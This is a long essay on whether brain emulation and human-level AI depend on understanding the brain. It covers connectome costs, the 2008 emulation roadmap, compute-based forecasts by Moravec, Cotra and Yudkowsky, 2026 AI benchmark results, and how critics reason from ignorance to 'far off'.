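The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen faster than the difficulty of recording neural activity. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $214 for the fly and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers will therefore probably have complete wiring maps of large brains long before they can record every neuron in one. They would then need to infer what the neurons do from how they look and connect, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

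Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal little about molecules. A picture of a synapse shows where two neurons meet, but it contains only limited clues to which substance passes between them and which receptors respond to it. Both affect how the receiving neuron behaves. There is some reason for optimism. Simone Holler and colleagues found in the mouse cortex that the size of a synapse predicts its strength, and Shiu's results suggest that a rough estimate of strength is good enough in some circuits.

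Recording part of the brain is of limited use because many different models can fit the same recording. If two neurons are often active together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To tell the models apart, researchers have to activate one neuron and see what the other does. A fly's brain has about twenty billion ordered pairs of neurons to test. Dean Pospisil and colleagues pointed out that only about 0.01 percent of pairs share a synapse, so researchers might need to test only around two million. This shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. Randi's experiment is a reason to doubt that assumption, at least in worms, where signals outside the synapses matter a great deal.

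Schons wants to train an AI system on many small pieces of brain for which researchers have both the wiring and the activity, so that it learns to predict activity from wiring alone. He compares this to speech recognition, where one successful program, Whisper, learned from 680,000 hours of recordings paired with text. Neuroscientists have very little paired data from mammals, and the best example is the MICrONS cubic millimetre. Schons thinks his plan is the most promising way forward but says it's unproven and might fail entirely. Even if it worked, Linden's gap between data and insight would remain.

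### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. In the 2026 essay for Asimov Press, the writer says that these figures once made brain emulation seem absurd to him. He now projects a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, and thinks his readers may live to see a human brain running on a computer.

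He bases this on three developments. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells to about twenty times its original size, so they can use light microscopes, which are usually cheaper. The non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron a random combination of proteins as a barcode, so researchers can identify pieces of the same cell without following it through every slice. PATHFINDER, an AI program from Google, speeds up proofreading to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, while Schons calculates that Wellcome's estimate implied about 800.

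That is an 84-fold improvement. If it carried over fully to the cost, Wellcome's proofreading bill would fall to between $83 million and $250 million, which could use up the $100 million before anyone had paid for the images. The projection therefore also depends on expansion microscopy or barcodes working on an entire mouse brain, which nobody had yet shown. Schons's own budget also suggests that the first map would cost more. He puts the initial investment at $150–250 million and the cost of each brain after that at $30–90 million, so mapping a single brain would cost at least $180 million.

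Past prices give another way to judge the projection. At $100 million, mapping each of the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost about $1.40, compared with around $1,000 for a typical rodent neuron in 2025. To reach that price in five years, the cost per neuron would have to halve about every six months. Between the worm map of 1986 and the fish maps of 2025, it halved about every five years on average, though this compares different animals. Some steps have improved much faster. Schons writes that in 2022, 1,000 GPUs would have needed 226 years to process the images of a mouse brain, and that by 2025 better software and chips had reduced this to one or two years.

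The $100 million figure is a projection, as Wellcome's was, and it comes from a writer who wants the work to happen. Still, Wellcome's experts made a careful estimate based on existing methods, and within three years new methods gave good reason to think it too high. Kurzweil had warned about this kind of error. But a connectome, like the human genome, has a known size and an agreed endpoint, so this case doesn't show that estimates of the time needed to understand the brain are too high by a similar factor.

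### The 2008 roadmap and Stanford's digital brain

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, estimated when a million-dollar computer would be fast enough to emulate a human brain. The date depended on how much detail the emulation needed. It was 2019 for a network of simple spiking neurons, 2033 for the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and 2044 or later for a model that includes the cells' chemistry. If electrical behaviour turned out to be enough, Sandberg and Bostrom expected human emulations before the middle of the century and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

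The 2019 date was too early. In 2024, Feng's team used more than 14,000 GPUs, which cost far more than a million dollars, and their model of simple neurons still ran 120 times slower than a brain. The later dates could still prove right. Even on Wellcome's slow schedule, researchers could have a mouse connectome by about 2040, in time for the roadmap's date for small mammals, but they would also have to work out how to infer activity from wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so it is unclear which of the roadmap's dates applies.

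Stanford University announced a different approach in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists there plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and use them to train an AI model that they call a digital twin of the human brain. Volunteers in the first round will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says there will be ten rounds, each adding another area of mental function to the model.

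The Transmitter adds that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. Stanford's scanners are unusually powerful, but they still measure the combined activity of many neurons. In *how close are we to a digital twin human brain*, the University of Warwick's account of its research, researchers argue that the fidelity of a digital brain depends on the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind it, not simply on how many neurons it contains. By that standard, Stanford's model could become very good at predicting brain scans without reproducing the circuits that cause them, which would make it a simulation. It might still help doctors choose treatments, one of the project's stated aims. But even complete success would not produce Markram's detailed model or Kurzweil's upload.

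## Whether human-level AI requires understanding the brain

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would follow within a few years of effective brain models, because he expected engineers to take much of its software from those models. Allen and Greaves disputed his dates but accepted a similar premise. In an extract in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, they write that software this advanced "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". If they are right, human-level AI depends on progress in a science that has advanced slowly. Otherwise, we can infer little about its date from Markram's failure to simulate a human brain on schedule.

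Kurzweil relied on the premise less in his 2011 reply than in his book. He said he was seeking biologically inspired methods that could speed up AI research, and that much of this research had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". If insights from the brain only speed up the work, engineers might reach human-level AI without them. But Kurzweil had derived the 2029 date from a schedule that assumed engineers would have those insights.

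### Three sources for the software

Allen and Greaves named three possible sources for the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a duplicate of a brain, or something equivalent built from scratch. They expected neuroscience to advance too slowly to provide the first, and they thought that modellers knew too little about how a brain's parts behave to produce the second. According to AI Impacts, they judged that AI research, which would have to provide the third, was far from its goal, was not improving exponentially, and would also be slowed by the complexity brake.

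Allen and Greaves's conclusion requires all three routes to be slow. If each had a 20 percent chance of succeeding by 2045, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). But if all three depend on the same missing knowledge, they will tend to fail together, and the combined chance will stay closer to 20 percent. Allen and Greaves evidently thought the routes shared this dependence. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as saying that without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition" we can't create the software that could start a singularity. Their case therefore depends more on this premise than on anything they observed about neuroscience.

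The premise that human-level AI requires understanding the brain is least convincing for AI built from scratch. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake describes what happens when scientists study a natural system, which nobody designed to be easy to understand. AI engineers choose their own designs and can prefer simple ones that work. Understanding cognition may also require much less knowledge than understanding the brain, as Good had already recognised when he distinguished human thought from the organ that produces it.

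### Copying a brain without a theory of it

Cannon thinks people can copy a brain before they can explain it. In his reply to Linden, he compared this to riding a bicycle, which people do without knowing the physics. He also used Linden's own example, genetics, to argue that an accurately reproduced genetic sequence will work like the natural one, whether or not anyone knows why. An emulation might therefore need only a sufficiently detailed scan, a computer that reproduces the details, and a robotic or virtual body.

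The genetic example also shows why the plan is difficult. A copied sequence works because someone puts it into a living cell, which already has the machinery to read it. A computer has no such machinery for a brain scan, so programmers have to write rules for how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs. Hanson's version of the argument allows for this, since he asks for good models of individual cells. But he and Cannon both deny that anyone needs a theory of how the cells together produce thoughts.

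Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also needs to know how all the parts work together. Hanson answered that a detailed enough emulation of a bird's body motions would fly. A century ago, people were much better at working out the principles of flight than at simulating bodies in detail, so they built planes. He didn't think this meant people must understand brains abstractly before they can emulate them.

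How much the two sides disagree depends on what "functions together" means. If it means how each part acts on its neighbours, Hanson already includes that in his cell models, and the long wait for a convincing model of the worm shows how hard that is to learn. If it means a theory of the whole animal, the fly model is evidence that modellers can sometimes do without one, since it predicted feeding responses from wiring.

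In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (October 2011) accepted Allen's point that a model must capture how the brain works over time as well as its structure. He saw no reason why scanners should improve only in spatial detail, and mentioned advances in fMRI. fMRI was a poor example because it takes seconds to register a change and cannot pick out single neurons. But he was cautious about the date, expecting people to model human brains "sometime this century" unless experts had underestimated the brain's essential complexity by many orders of magnitude.

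The blogger J. L. Carroll agreed with Cannon that copying could work without understanding, but pointed out that it takes more computing power. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ cps applies only if programmers know what each part of the brain does and can write more efficient software to do the same job. Programmers who don't know what the neurons do can't simplify them, and Carroll estimated that they would need about 10¹⁹ cps. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed between 2022 and 2025, but he didn't expect it to be available for a thousand dollars until about 2058, or later if chips began to improve more slowly.

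The thousandfold difference explains only part of Carroll's delay. Kurzweil also used 10¹⁹ cps for uploading, and he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much in the early 2030s. The other 25 years or so come from Carroll's slower growth rate. He saw ordinary exponential growth in most of the data, while Kurzweil saw the growth rate itself increasing. If a supercomputer costs $100 million, the same power will cost a thousand dollars after about 17 doublings in computing power per dollar, so Carroll's dates imply a doubling roughly every two years.

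The first emulation could run on an expensive machine, so 2058 is a better estimate of when emulations will be cheap than of when the first one will run. Carroll's main point still holds, though. Kurzweil's hardware dates for human-level AI assume efficient software, so anyone who gives up on understanding the brain has to recalculate them.

### What the history of flight suggests

Engineers who build AI from scratch need neither a copy of the brain nor a complete theory of it. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that building AI this way will be difficult. He was forecasting "transformative AI", which includes human-level machines but also less general ones that would change the world as much, such as very powerful research tools.

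Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce complicated and mysterious organisms even when a simple design would do. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, so evolution favoured clever ways of getting more out of a small one. A longer childhood would give a young animal more to learn from but also more chances to die, so being born with instincts is an advantage. He adds that much of the brain's complexity may serve to make animals pursue survival and reproduction, which has little to do with intelligence. Even if engineers could reach their goal with a simple network ten times the size of his brain, he says, his brain would still look as complicated and mysterious as it does.

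An observation favours a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that brains would puzzle us if thinking machines were far off, and a 95 percent chance if the machines were near. Learning that brains are puzzling would then multiply the odds that thinking machines are far off by only about 1.04.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the aeroplane. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things that nobody understood about birds, such as how buzzards soar without flapping and how birds control their flight. Kokotajlo guessed that engines' power-to-weight ratio had mattered more than solving these mysteries. An assistant's graph of data on old engines shows that powered flight arrived at about the time when engines matched bird muscle on this ratio. He concluded that insight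 and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not which decade it came in.

A stronger engine increases the number of aircraft designs that work, so an inventor needs less insight to find one. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that it makes every design fly. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with a hundred times the power. Kokotajlo thinks the same is true of artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that adjust the strengths of their connections during training. He takes the key variables for these networks to be their size and the length of their training.

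The Wright brothers did learn from birds, however. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, helped to develop simple models of lift, and tested the models in wind tunnels. This fits Kokotajlo's account if several inventors would have found such models within a few years. It is also a reason to expect that AI engineers will need a few principles from the brain, though they probably won't need to copy its biological details.

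Flight and AI also differ. An engineer in 1900 could measure an engine's power and weight and compare them with a bird's, but nobody agrees on how much computing a brain does, and Kokotajlo deliberately left the terms "size" and "training time" vague. An aeroplane also had to do only one thing that birds do, whereas a human-level AI has to do the full range of human intellectual work. The analogy therefore suits transformative AI better than human-level AI. Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like someone to study other inventions with biological counterparts.

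He also explains that a critic who points to some property of the brain has to show that AI needs it, and that engineers won't find it soon after their networks are large enough. *Why Brains Beat AI* responds to Kokotajlo's later forecast that leading AI companies might set off a dangerous cascade by 2027. It names complexity, plasticity and social learning as advantages of the brain. Complexity fails the first requirement, because a simpler machine may do the same work. Plasticity, the brain's capacity to keep changing with experience, is a better candidate for something AI needs, because managing a company or running a laboratory requires continual learning.

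Kokotajlo's own best example is that people need far less data to learn than neural networks do. This might not matter for driving trucks, where there is plenty of data, but a machine that manages a corporation would make expensive mistakes while it learned, and its skills might be obsolete by the time it had them. If making networks bigger does not solve the problem, and decades of research have not either, it could delay transformative AI for a long time. Kokotajlo thought this a good argument but did not yet accept it. In a later discussion he added in its favour that inefficient learners need more computing power to train, and that the supply would be limited over the next few years, so a machine that arrives soon has to learn efficiently even if a later one would not.

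### The brain as a measure of computing power

Some forecasters consider only the computing power or size of the brain and ignore how it works. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow immediately. Supercomputers reached that speed by then without producing human-level AI.

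In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced a more elaborate forecast. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a brain, how much computing it would take to train such a network, and when somebody could afford it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole tradition in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of mostly imaginary conversations with the forecasters.

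| Forecaster | Quantity taken from biology | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing that a brain does: 10¹³ operations a second | Human-level AI in about 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | The same: 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second | A thousand dollars buys this much in 2023 |
| Someone on the internet, about 2006 | Computing that all brains did in the course of evolution: roughly 10⁴³ operations in total | Human-level AI not soon |
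| Cotra, 2020 | Size of a brain, used to calculate the cost of training an equally large network | Median date of 2050 |

A forecast made with Cotra's method can depend heavily on one uncertain number, the "effective horizon", which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made a network better or worse. In her model, the experience a network needs for training is proportional to its size multiplied by this horizon. The horizon might be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, and a day or more for a long project. Moving from a second to a day multiplies the training by 86,400, or about 16.4 doublings. If affordable computing power doubled every two years, this would delay the date by about 33 years. Kokotajlo and another forecaster each ran the model assuming that a short horizon is enough. Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and the other's was 2041,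 a difference that arose because the forecasters had also changed other settings.

Yudkowsky objected that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but know very little about the other two. He compared Moravec to someone who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

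Cotra did allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that better methods would halve the computing power needed for a given task every two to three years. If affordable computing power also doubles every two years, a thousandfold shortfall closes in about 11 years instead of 20. But Yudkowsky thought it wrong to treat growing knowledge as a steady reduction in the computing power that one method needs, because researchers switch to different methods. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated leading human players at Go. By Yudkowsky's calculation, a steady reduction implies that someone with only the techniques of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, a result he evidently regarded as absurd.

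He also argued that comparing resources would also support false conclusions. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. And if engineers needed only as much computing power as evolution used, supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

These are good reasons not to treat Moravec's or Cotra's figure as the middle of a range, with error equally likely on either side. Yudkowsky was still confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind as powerful as a human one with less computing power than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do most of its work in parallel, whereas a chip can do a billion steps one after another in a second. On this view, the brain's computing power is an upper limit on what a skilled designer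 would need, but it can't be used to predict a date because nobody knows when designers will be skilled enough.

The same ignorance undermines confident forecasts that human-level AI is far away. As a teenager in 1999, Yudkowsky made the opposite mistake, giving 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control. He now counts this forecast among the failures of the method. He also noticed that Cotra's median was exactly thirty years after her report, which fits a joke by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. The match is a reason for suspicion, but a sound calculation could also give thirty years.

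### What AI took from neuroscience

The brain influenced the design of today's leading AI systems, but mostly through an old and simple model of it. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. *The Neuron That Wanted to Be God* explains that modern networks, including the transformer behind ChatGPT, give their inputs different weights and use more complicated functions than a threshold, which allows them to learn.

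In a talk for the US National Academies, *Neuroscience → AI*, Patel (2023) showed a slide joking that AI should be more grateful to neuroscience for neural networks, learning rules and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). All three are central to current systems, but researchers developed the basic ideas decades ago, without a connectome or a detailed model of any brain region. This history therefore gives little support to Kurzweil's expectation that better scanners would supply the software.

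The resemblance is also limited. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Artificial networks lack the variety of real neurons. Engineers usually train them by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network and adjusts every connection to reduce it. The brain probably learns in some other way. A friend of Kokotajlo listed further differences, including the brain's ability to grow new neurons and to reassign tissue after damage. But one neuroscientist in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) thinks that, for some kinds of information processing, modern AI already works more like the brain than most people suppose.

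Of Allen and Greaves's three sources, today's systems come from building from scratch, with a few borrowed ideas. Engineers choose a network's structure and training method, and the training sets billions of connection strengths that nobody wrote and nobody can fully interpret. They didn't first work out how cognition functions and then write it into a program. Allen and Greaves had not considered that engineers might produce an ability without a theory of it.

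In *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), an anonymous blogger warned researchers against imitating neurons to some level of fidelity and then vastly enlarging the model until it reached human-level intelligence. He called this a "dead end trap" that would waste many billions of dollars. AI companies have since spent far more than that on enlarging networks of much cruder neurons, so their results are a reasonable test of his warning.

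### What AI systems can do in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction to METR's method lowered the figures for recent systems by up to a fifth, which hardly affects a sixtyfold increase. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

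The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests something closer to what critics say is missing. A system has to work out how an unfamiliar, game-like environment behaves without instructions. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading systems scored about half a percent. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the system as it works. The difference suggests that some of the remaining weakness was in how the system kept track of its work, and that engineers could partly compensate for it without neuroscience. The foundation did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was a general intelligence.

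Open-ended work is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but human-level AI would have to do this kind of work well, and a benchmark with fixed answers can easily miss it.

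These results contradict Allen and Greaves's judgment that AI research was unlikely to improve fast. They also refute the premise in its general form, since engineers without a deep scientific understanding of cognition have created software that does many hours of skilled intellectual work. But Allen and Greaves were writing about software that could start a singularity, and no system has started one. They could still be right that the remaining progress toward such software requires an understanding of cognition that nobody has.

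The evidence doesn't support Kurzweil's derivation either, because he expected brain models to make human-level AI possible, and engineers have come this far without them. This progress also doesn't bring uploading much closer. A language model contains no record of any person's neurons, so Linden's doubts about the date of uploading are as reasonable as they were in 2011.

### What may still be missing

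Some of the best-known AI researchers deny that larger versions of today's systems will be enough to reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, calls large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals) "not a viable path" to it, according to the magazine Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a machine needs a model of how the physical world behaves and can't get one from text alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike those in their training data. In September 2026, the newspaper Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reported that he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was a general intelligence.

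Neuroscientists at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre say that brains have some abilities AI lacks. Brains are very good at learning new things without forgetting old ones, and people can learn a language or make sense of their surroundings without vast amounts of data. One neuroscientist adds that computers have no inherent goals. Another expects AI with a body to exist one day and finds the idea both fascinating and scary.

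The objections about learning without forgetting and learning from little data are the strongest by Kokotajlo's test. Much human work depends on both abilities, so there is a good case that human-level AI needs them, but it is harder to show that engineers won't find out how to build them soon. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is a reason for caution. That test also measures how well a system copes with something new, and the scores from half a year earlier would have supported a confident claim that AI could hardly do this at all. But a system that learns the rules of a game in one session has not shown that it can keep learning for years, as an employee does.

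Even if something essential is missing, it might not come from neuroscience. LeCun's criticism, for example, is mainly a proposal for a different kind of AI, which engineers could develop without first explaining how the brain models the world. A critic who argues that we must understand the brain because language models are not enough has to rule out such alternatives, and none of the objections above does so.

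There is still a case for studying the brain. Kokotajlo quotes an observer who says that AI companies such as OpenAI expect a network to learn nearly everything from data, while academics, especially those with a background in neuroscience, think engineers will have to build in many assumptions about the world. Zador's examples of animals born with complicated abilities support the academics' view, at least if a machine has to learn as quickly as an animal does. Engineers may not need to build in as much if the machine can learn from a thousand lifetimes of text and video instead.

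Other researchers want to copy features of the brain to make AI safer. They point out that people cope well in unfamiliar conditions, explore the world without much danger, understand what others mean, and can cooperate. If these abilities depend on the brain's structure and how it learns, neuroscientists might help engineers build machines that share them. This would be a good reason to fund neuroscience even if human-level AI arrives without it. It would also give neuroscientists a deadline that Kurzweil did not plan for, since their findings would be most useful before engineers build human-level AI by other means.

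## How critics move from "not understood" to "far off" or "never"

Many critics of the singularity start from a fact that hardly anyone disputes, which is that scientists do not understand how the brain thinks. They conclude that machines as capable as people are far off, or even impossible. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Scientists do not understand the brain.
2. Therefore, they will not understand it soon.
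3. Therefore, no machine will match it soon.

Each "therefore" needs an extra premise, and so does the stronger claim that no machine will ever match the brain.

| Inference | Premise it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From "not understood" to "not understood soon" | The remaining work is large compared with the pace of progress | Progress has been slow, but nobody can measure what remains |
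| From "not understood soon" to "not matched soon" | Engineers cannot build such a machine without understanding the brain | Engineers have built very capable AI without it, though not yet human-level AI |
| From "not soon" to "never" | Thinking depends on something that no machine could reproduce | Nobody has identified such a thing |

If a critic is 80 percent sure of each of the first two premises and treats them as independent, she can be only 64 percent sure that both are true (0.8 × 0.8). She may have other reasons to think such machines are far off, but this argument alone does not justify much confidence.

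### From "too optimistic" to "never"

Critics differ greatly in how much they claim. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, took one of the more moderate positions in *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), three years before Linden used nearly the same title. He granted that people might build superintelligent AI and upload their brains within a century, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

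| Critic | Claim | Best argument | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linden, 2011 | Useful uploading by the 2020s or even the 2030s seems too optimistic | Insight into the brain grows much more slowly than data | Somebody uploads a working mind before 2040 |
| Aaronson, 2008 | The singularity is possible, but probably not near | Researchers cannot yet answer much easier questions | A singularity by 2045 would count heavily against him |
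| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | People will still be wondering at the end of the century whether it is near | The software requires a deep understanding of cognition, which comes slowly | A singularity before 2100 |
| Horgan, 2008 | The singularity is a religious vision, not a scientific one | Nobody has cracked the neural code | A human-level machine, built while the code is unsolved, would refute the argument but not the label |
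| Nicolelis, 2013 | The brain is not computable, so no engineering can reproduce it | A brain's most important features come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells | A computer model that does everything a brain does |

Aaronson's main argument compares human-level AI to P versus NP, an open question in his own field about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Computer scientists can state the question precisely and would recognise an answer, but they do not know how to settle even much easier questions that probably have to come first. Aaronson thinks human-level AI is in the same position. He had also programmed a team of soccer-playing robots, and says he learned a lot about passing a ball but little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away,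 although he allowed for surprises.

This is a better reason for pessimism than the mere fact that nobody understands the brain, because unsolved easier problems are evidence of how far away a harder one is. But that holds only if the easier problems must be solved first. Neuroscientists still cannot fully explain how a worm's 300 neurons produce its behaviour, yet engineers have written software that converses and writes programs. Michael Vassar, one of Aaronson's readers, also doubted the guess itself. He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

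Horgan's claim is harder to place on this scale because it describes the believers and gives no date. He found the wish for transcendence understandable but thought scientists and engineers should work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead of fantasies of escape. Someone could agree with all this and still expect human-level AI by 2029. Horgan's evidence against the forecasts is that the neural code remains unsolved, which matters only to the extent that engineers need the code.

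Nicolelis compared the brain to the stock market, which nobody can predict by calculation. However, a system can be unpredictable and still be computable. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day three months from now, because small measurement errors grow quickly, but their models still produce realistic storms. An emulated brain would likewise soon diverge from the original, but that would not stop it from thinking. To support his conclusion, Nicolelis would have to show that thinking depends on a brain process that no program can approximate well enough. Even that would rule out only emulation, and engineers could still build a machine that does the same intellectual work in another way.

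### Three mistakes in arguing with believers

In 2010 the website Singularity Hub called for better critics of the singularity. A better critic would say when she expects it, or how likely she thinks it is by some date. Gerald Loeb, a professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California, did neither in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015). He wrote that scientists cannot anticipate how long it might take to replicate human intelligence, but he ended by advising readers not to bet on the singularity being close. If scientists cannot anticipate how long it will take, there is no basis for that advice or for the reassurance in his title.

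Loeb argues that scientific discoveries can make a goal more distant even as technology improves. Rockets improved enormously in the twentieth century, but astronomers also discovered billions of galaxies, so the edge of the known universe receded faster than anyone could travel. He thinks neuroscientists are doing the same to AI by finding ever more complexity in each neuron. But the discovery of distant galaxies did not make the Moon harder to reach, and a new finding about neurons does not make it harder to build a machine that can do people's work. Loeb himself expected networks of much simpler artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete.

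Proponents can also make forecasts too vague to score. In a 2014 debate with the novelist Ramez Naam, published as *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the futurist George Dvorsky wrote that timelines "don't really matter" and that only feasibility did.

Another mistake is to judge the believers' motives instead of their claims. Shermer (2012), in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, wrote that he becomes suspicious whenever a prophet expects the biggest event in history to happen in his own lifetime, a tendency others call the Maes–Garreau law. He asked to hear, for once, a prediction for the year 2525 or 7510, and attributed Kurzweil's appeal to hope. Hope can distort judgment, so the suspicion is reasonable when an audience has only the forecaster's word. But Kurzweil published his calculations, and their quality doesn't depend on whether he wants to live forever. If a singularity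 does happen, the people who correctly predict it shortly beforehand will also have predicted it for their own lifetimes.

Critics have motives too. A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's blog post on scientific pessimism suggested that scientists call things distant because wrongly predicting that something will come soon makes them look like mere enthusiasts, while wrongly predicting that it won't does them little harm. This motive could explain why a scientist said that AI was fifty years away, but it does not show that she was wrong.

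Critics also attack weaker claims than the ones proponents make, as Myers did when he refuted a plan to compute a brain from DNA. Naam objected that a singularity in mathematics is a point where a value goes to infinity, and that a machine twice as smart as a person could not make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered, "No one is claiming that." He explained that "singularity" usually means a very large improvement in a fairly short time, which is also closer to Kurzweil's meaning. Dvorsky was undecided about whether it would happen that fast.

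The word "singularity" is easier to defend mathematically than Naam suggests. When one of Aaronson's readers complained that an exponential curve never reaches infinity, Aaronson replied that it would be different if the growth periods themselves kept shrinking exponentially. If the first doubling of computing power takes ten years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years, so the formula gives infinite computing power after twenty years. Physical limits would stop any real machine before then. Aaronson accepted the term but disputed Kurzweil's optimism about technology, which is a much more important disagreement than the one about the word.

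Naam's better arguments do not depend on the definition. He pointed out that for many hard computational problems, exponentially more computing power yields only roughly linear progress, and that drug research has slowed even as its tools have improved. If designing better minds is similar, a machine that can improve itself may still improve slowly. He believed that smarter-than-human AI was possible in principle but much further away than the most enthusiastic proponents thought.

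### Treating ignorance as a measure of difficulty

Shermer also wrote that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. His evidence was that scientists were clueless about how a roundworm "thinks" and did not know how the brain produces conscious thoughts or where the self is located. Knowing how little people understood in 2012 is not enough to tell whether learning the rest would take thirty years or three hundred.

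Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in 2008, in a comment on Aaronson's essay. He thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for positive knowledge that it was difficult and distant. Yudkowsky argued that astronomers can be confident there is no clever shortcut to making a star from hydrogen because they know what it takes, whereas nobody knows what it takes to make a mind.

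Muehlhauser's *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012) developed the point with three historical cases. At the time, he ran the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of superhuman AI, so he was not a neutral observer.

| Forecaster | What he said would not happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | People would not fly for fifty years | He and his brother flew two years later |
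| Ernest Rutherford, physicist, 1933 | Nobody would get a source of power from transforming atoms | A reactor first ran in 1942, and one first generated electricity in 1951 |
| George Polya, mathematician, 1954 | No machine would ever draw probabilistic inferences | By 1988, researchers had practical methods for programming computers to do so |

Wright is the most instructive of the three, because he had no reason to want flight to be far off and knew as much about the problem as anyone. Muehlhauser thinks Wright was so close to the difficulties that he took not seeing a solution as evidence of how long one would take. Muehlhauser also suspects that predicting "not soon" feels like ordinary scientific caution, even when it is as confident a prediction as "soon".

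The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts that the day after Rutherford called the idea of atomic power "moonshine", the physicist Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford threw him out when he came to discuss it.

Rutherford may still have had the better argument in 1933. Physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938, so Szilard had an idea for a chain reaction but no known material that would sustain one. *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* is a request for examples like this, in which a pessimist was wrong but had the stronger argument on the evidence of the time. Rutherford had good reason to say that the known methods would not produce useful power, but he was wrong to extend that claim to methods nobody had thought of yet.

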